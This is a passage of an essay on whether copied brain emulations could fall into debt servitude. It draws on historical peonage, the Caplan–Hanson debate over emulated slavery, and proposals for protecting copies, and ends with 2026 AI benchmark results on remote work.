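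A lender might answer that the new copies would not exist without the debt, and that a life in debt is better than none. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. Bales agrees with Kavka that this would be wrong even if the child was better off than if it had never existed. Bradley and Saad make a similar point about Emma, using the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that helping a colleague get a large pay rise does not entitle someone to steal $1,000 from her.

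The indebted copy is more like Kavka's couple than like most parents who pledged their children. A father who borrowed against his daughter's labor in a famine was usually trying to feed a family that already existed, and she might have starved without the loan. A copy that makes more copies to share its debt creates both the workers and the expense of keeping them alive.

In some respects, the comparison with pledged children is also too harsh on the person who is copied. Unlike a pledged child, who could not understand the agreement and earned far less than an adult, a new copy would start with an adult's skills and understand the loan, and it might remember deciding to take it.

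Parents usually care about their children, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that profit-seeking firms and governments might create digital minds without caring about them. A court could free a child pledged into servitude and send the child to relatives, who would only need to provide food, but a freed copy would still need a computer to run on.

The Frankish law of 819 protected only children born before their father gave up his freedom. Copies would need a rule that also protected those made after servitude began. Such a rule could limit each copy's starting debt to the cost of its own computer. The copy in the example could then still make two more copies, but it could not use them to shorten its own service.

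## Would debt servitude spread among emulations?

The emulated lawyer's copy could enter servitude through a loan the lawyer agreed to before the copy existed. Whether many copies would do so depends partly on what employers and lenders would gain, which two economists debated in June and July 2016. Robin Hanson had just published *The Age of Em*, in which emulated people do nearly all the work. His colleague Bryan Caplan replied in several posts on the economics site Econlib that most of these workers would in effect be slaves.

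### Caplan's five premises

Caplan eventually set out his argument on Econlib as five premises:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not either.
2. Biological people would at first decide whom to copy and what each copy woke up to. Without moral or legal barriers they would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of the options.
3. Barriers aside, an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is not knowing what they can do, especially if he can choose docile people to copy.
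4. Copying would remove this ignorance. An employer could run a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and punish any later copy that did worse.
5. Owners would not loosen their control over time, because treating emulations well would cost more as the economy grew, and workers chosen for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he calls this a great outcome for humanity. If he is wrong about consciousness but right about how owners would behave, the outcome would be terrible.

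Caplan bases the premise about ignorance on his reading of how slave owners behaved. They often offered rewards as well as punishments, which he attributes in another Econlib post to their poor information. An owner who threatened to execute everyone whose output fell below the ninetieth percentile would have to kill nine workers in ten. If he knew exactly what each worker could do, he could demand that amount from each and would rarely have to carry out the threat.

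Hanson had argued that modern employers almost never inflict pain, so pain is probably of little use in skilled jobs. Caplan answered that they avoid it because free workers would quit. He cites the Soviet nuclear program, whose scientists feared execution if they failed and built a bomb quickly. He accepts that Soviet and Nazi labor camps produced little, but says their main purpose was to crush enemies. The nuclear program is weak evidence, because the scientists had other reasons to work hard, and the effect of fear can't be isolated from a single project.

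### Hanson's case for debt

In a reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treated control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate rights, which other people can hold in different combinations.

| Arrangement | What the worker controls | Hanson's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Almost nothing | Rowing a galley, digging in a silver mine, picking cotton |
| Mixed control | Many details of the work, and some of the income | Domestic slaves, and jobs that need judgment |
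| Debt | Job, home and daily life, as long as the payments arrive | Ordinary loans; some city slaves in the American South paid a fixed sum plus a share of their earnings |
| Ransom | Whatever rights the worker and their associates can buy back | Slaves who bought their freedom, often on credit |

He thinks full control works best in simple jobs and damages motivation in complex ones. Since most emulated workers would have complex jobs, he concludes that "debt should be good enough" and that owners could get little more from slavery than from a loan.

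Hanson's argument that most emulations would not be slaves is less reassuring than it sounds, because one of his reasons is that debt is useful. He and Caplan therefore agree that many emulations might have to work for somebody else's benefit. Under Hanson's version of debt, workers could still change jobs, but a copy that lost this freedom would be in much the same position as a worker on a Yucatán estate.

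In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economist Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected Hanson's estimate that slaves were about 10 percent of the population of the American South. They were at least 25 percent in Tennessee and as much as 57 percent in South Carolina. Hanson had also suggested that poor credit markets might explain why Southern owners did not turn slaves into debtors, but Hansen pointed out that planters had well-developed credit markets for buying slaves. This shows that slavery can thrive in an economy where loans are common, though not that slaves could have borrowed the price of their freedom, since the credit went to owners.

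### Weak points on both sides

Caplan's weakest premise is that an owner could test a few dozen copies and know what to expect from the rest. Peter McCluskey, who had reviewed *The Age of Em*, objected in an Econlib comment that this is plausible only if the work stays much the same. A test can show how fast a copy drafts a standard contract, but not what it should achieve on a new kind of dispute. One Econlib commenter had employed a prisoner on work release who could not risk disagreeing with him. He found the man more productive when he later came back as a free worker.

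McCluskey also doubted that biological owners could supervise such fast workers. If an owner checked on typical emulations once a day, the emulations would experience three or four years between checks. McCluskey compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. Top managers might do millennia of work between checks. Emulations might also start their own companies and grow rich before biological people could react.

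An owner could monitor fast emulated workers by using emulated overseers who ran at the same speed. Shulman describes teams of monitors that regularly return to an earlier saved state so that their loyalties never drift. McCluskey expects emulated managers to sympathize with their workers, but Caplan notes that plantation owners chose overseers who lacked sympathy, and an owner who found one such person could copy them. A lender wouldn't need overseers, because software can check at any speed whether a payment has arrived. The difficulty of watching fast minds therefore makes debt more attractive than ownership.

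Hanson expects few emulations to fall into slavery, because those who became poor could run more slowly and stay free. He also argues in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that because the first scans would destroy the brain, people would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment. But he concedes that if the law allowed slavery and one productive emulation became a slave, "copies of it could fill a whole slave sector". This weakens his argument, because it would then matter little how many others stayed free. A thief or later owner of the file would also have no obligation to meet the volunteers' expectations, although Hanson thinks well-designed computers could prevent theft.

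The concession leaves him relying on the claim that slavery is inefficient in complex jobs. Caplan has a good answer in Econlib's post on Hanson's attempt to restate his views. He argues that the threat to quit has a large effect on who gets the income. Suppose a copy does work worth 100, costs 60 to run, and earns 90 because it could go to another employer, leaving its employer with 10. An employer who could stop it from leaving and paid it only 60 would make 25 even if the unhappy copy's output fell to 85. A lender who could keep a copy from leaving would gain in the same way.

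Hanson argues in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, that low wages would remove the motive to own emulations, because an owner would gain little from a worker whose wage as a free worker would barely cover its upkeep. Emulations could still be in debt, since those with low wages would have the most trouble repaying loans.

### Testing the historical conditions

Debts became servitude in Yucatán, the American South and South Asia where several conditions reinforced one another. Copying minds would change all of these conditions, mostly for the worse.

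| Condition | Effect of copying | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Need for credit | Strengthens it | Every copy needs a computer before it can earn anything, and has no savings unless the original provides some |
| Few lenders | Weakens it before copying | Lenders anywhere could compete to finance a copy, and the computer would give them some security. Once the copy was running, its host might keep other lenders away |
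| No way to leave | Strengthens it if the lender runs the computer; otherwise weakens it | A copy could cross an ocean over a network, but only if its host sent the file |
| State enforcement | Weakens the need for it | A lender who hosted the copy could pause it without a court or a sheriff |
| No legal personhood | Strengthens it | Mary Clark and Lonzo Bailey could appeal to a court, while a court might treat a copy as software that somebody owns |
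| Falling wages | Strengthens it | New copies could enter a trade almost at once, and cheaper hardware would lower wages without lowering old debts |
| Deception at entry | Weakens it for an original, strengthens it for an old scan | The original could ask copies who were already working, but a lender could run a scan that had heard nothing |

Wages would largely determine how long a debt lasted. Hanson expects them to be near subsistence, and McCluskey asked in his review whether that meant 1 percent above it or 50 percent. A reply that appears to be Hanson's contains a guess that 10 percent would be typical. If hardware and power cost what they do in LoadBear's 2040 and interest is 10 percent, a copy earning 10 percent more than it needed for power, worn hardware and interest would clear its debt in about twelve years. At 1 percent it would take 33 years, which is most of a working life,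 and at 50 percent just under four, which is shorter than most English servants' terms.

Many copies would not exist long enough to repay a debt. Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies, deleted after a short task. Somebody else, probably their employer or the rest of the copy family, would have to pay for the computer they used. Debts lasting for years would mainly affect the minority of copies that somebody kept running.

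### Control of the hardware

Masters in Maryland had to advertise for runaways, pay rewards and go to court. A lender who ran the copy's computer would have more control with less effort. If the lawyer's copy decided on Thursday to work for another firm, the lender could refuse to send its file, cut its connection or pause it. The lender could also delete the copy and restart the version saved on Monday, which would have no memory of wanting to leave. *Bailey v. Alabama* stopped a state from jailing people who quit, but the lender could do all of this without the state.

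Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, offers a way to measure this power. He takes from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis the idea that one person is vulnerable to another if they need something that only the other can supply and the other is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. Someone is less vulnerable if there are several independent suppliers, if they need the thing less, or if rules limit when a supplier can refuse. A copy whose lender is also its only host is close to the worst case, because it needs the lender's computer to exist.

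The philosopher Anders Sandberg has proposed that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. Ownership would help less if an emulated person had borrowed the money to buy the hardware, because the lender could repossess it after a missed payment. The law could bar lenders from seizing hardware while somebody was running on it, much as American law limits what creditors can take from wages, but lenders would then charge more or lend less.

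A copy in debt could also try running more slowly. If hardware costs are proportional to speed, as Hanson assumes, a copy that owed $20,060 for its computer could in principle sell nine-tenths of it, repay nine-tenths of the loan, and run at a tenth of its former speed. This works only while the computer is worth as much as the debt. If the price of hardware had already halved, the sale would bring in $9,027 and leave a debt of $11,033. Interest would be about $1,100 a year, while the slowed copy could earn only about $550.

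Interest would also build up quickly from a slow copy's point of view. At a tenth of human speed, ten calendar years pass for each year the copy experiences, and in that time an unpaid debt at 10 percent annual interest would grow to 2.6 times its size. Running slowly would be a reasonable retirement for a copy without debts, but it would rarely help one that owed money.

### What a copy family could do

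A copy family could warn its members much better than an Indian village could warn a recruit. A copy deciding whether to sign could ask others who had already worked for the lender, and their answers would be unusually good evidence because they had started with the same mind. Hanson expects lenders to punish a whole family for one member's default, and a family could likewise refuse to work for a lender who cheated one of its members.

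Families of copies could also bargain collectively with lenders. Shulman argues that copies with the same stable values could keep agreements among themselves without a court to enforce them. A family with a valuable skill could limit its numbers to keep the price of its labor high. But this works only if no other family has the skill. Otherwise, a lender could respond to a strike by turning to another family that accepts its terms, and would lose little.

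A lender would want to separate copies from their relatives. It could cut their connections, run scans made before the warnings started, or choose people who had no contact with their families. LoadBear's insistence on an uncensored line to outsiders would prevent the lender from cutting connections, but would help a copy run from an old scan only if the copy thought to ask what had happened since the scan was made.

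A copy family could also become the master of its own members. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposes that the law treat each copy family as a single citizen, with a fixed number of votes and a basic income, and let it govern itself. This would discourage families from making more copies than they could support. The commenter suggests that something like child protection services could remove abused members. Another commenter objects that a family allowed to delete its members without penalty could surely abuse them too. Solon's law against selling daughters and sisters addressed the same problem in Athenian households.

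### Competing protectors

Chomanski doubts that any single authority would protect emulations reliably. He imagines a genie who offers to give a frozen embryo a decent human life, but only with a device inside it that lets a man called Balthasar change its personality or kill it at the press of a button. Balthasar could accept the offer if everyone always acted justly, but it would be wrong to accept if everyone were cruel. Among ordinary people, whether he may accept depends on what would stop him from abusing the device. Anyone who makes an emulation is in the same position.

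Chomanski raises problems with several kinds of official protection. Interest groups could capture a licensing system. Studies have found that investigations by child protection services did not improve children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. Voters could in principle correct bad officials, but most know little about policy and might not care about emulations.

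He proposes instead that emulations buy protection from competing agencies and switch if an agency serves them badly. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, because each would be a potential customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete for their taxes.

Competition protected English recruits while they were choosing a contract but did much less for them once a planter had bought it. Chomanski's agencies would extend competition into the period of service, when servants most needed it. But he assumes that emulations could earn an income and spend some of it on protection. If protection cost $450 a year, the copy that would have cleared its debt in twelve years would need almost eighteen. A copy whose wages did not cover its interest could not pay for protection, and a paused copy could not contact an agency.

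Two of Chomanski's other suggestions would help with this. He notes that if an emulation is the same person as the original, people could sign up with an agency before being scanned. The lawyer could then pay the fee herself and have the agency keep a backup of her copy, making deletion less of a threat. For emulated animals, which could not make contracts, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. Outsiders could do the same for copies that a lender had paused or cut off.

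Someone could also run copies in secret. Chomanski replies that making emulations would take so much money and staff that it would be hard to hide, and that agencies might detect a secret laboratory from its energy use. This is a fair point about the laboratories that make the first emulations, but Hanson worries in Overcoming Bias that people would secretly copy existing ones. Once hardware was cheap, this would take only a computer, and detecting the copies might require inspecting every object large enough to hold one.

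### Would anyone pay an emulated worker?

Copy debt makes sense for a lender only if the copy can earn wages. Hanson's scenario assumes that emulations would live through centuries of their own time before anyone built human-level AI from scratch. One commenter on Overcoming Bias instead expected engineers to understand some brain regions before others and build useful AI from the parts they understood, so that machines could take over the economy before anyone had uploaded a whole person.

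The AI systems of late 2026 did not come about in quite that way, but they can already do some of the work that Hanson expected emulations to do. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 paid projects that took people 29 hours on average, drawn from the freelance site Upwork. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) ("Will AI take over all remote work?") reports that the best model completed 2.5 percent of them to a professional standard in October 2025 and 41.3 percent by 10 November 2026. The next best model completed 21.3 percent. The test leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and projects that last months.

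Other tests give very different scores:

- Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The two leading models scored 65 percent on average.
- OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 35 percent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).
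- PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July that agents could complete only about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley.
- The best model scored 12 percent on a November test of long assignments in simulated workplaces, and nearly every model scored zero in law and finance, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

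The emulated lawyer would therefore still have work if she existed today. But Schons estimates that she would need about 20,000 graphics processors to run, and he doesn't expect a first human emulation before the late 2040s, which gives AI systems roughly two decades to improve. The scores above come from different tests and can't be combined into a forecast, but the tests with earlier results show large gains within about a year. AI will probably be able to do most computer-based work before anyone can emulate a particular person.

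The price of AI would then limit what a copy could earn. At LoadBear's prices, a copy must earn $2.06 an hour to cover its costs and interest. If an AI system did the same legal work for $1 an hour, no lender would finance the copy expecting repayment from its wages, and no employer would gain by enslaving it for that work. Some jobs might remain for emulated people, for instance where clients wanted a particular person or the law required a human decision, but far fewer than in Hanson's scenario.

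People might still have themselves scanned for other reasons, such as surviving a fatal illness. If they could not earn wages, they would depend on savings, relatives or public support to pay for power and hardware. Someone who ran out of all three might sell whatever others would still buy, such as permission to copy, edit or experiment on their mind. That would be closer to self-sale in a famine than to debt peonage. In the Russian famine of 1601–03, owners expelled slaves who cost more to feed than their work was worth, and a host could similarly switch off an emulation that cost more to run than it brought in.
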